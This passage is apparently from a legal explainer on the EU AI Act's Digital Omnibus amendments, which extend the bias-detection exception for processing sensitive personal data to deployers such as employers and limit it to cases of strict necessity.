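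The exception is now broader. Amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* describes how the exception now extends to other providers and to *deployers*, the organizations that use AI systems. An employer that buys a hiring system may therefore be able to rely on the exception directly, instead of leaving the work to the vendor.

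IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* says that the permission applies only when using the data is strictly necessary for detecting and mitigating bias. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for this limit in January 2026, along with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards. The permission is in the new Article 4a of the AI Act. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes it from a proposed change to the GDPR, which would cover sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets.

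Whether using sensitive data is strictly necessary may depend on the task. The original Article 10(5) allowed its use only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. If regulators read the new rule the same way, a developer who can find a race direction with synthetic scenarios would struggle to justify using applicants' real ethnic origins for that step. An employer has a stronger case for using real data to check whether the edited system treats its own applicants fairly.
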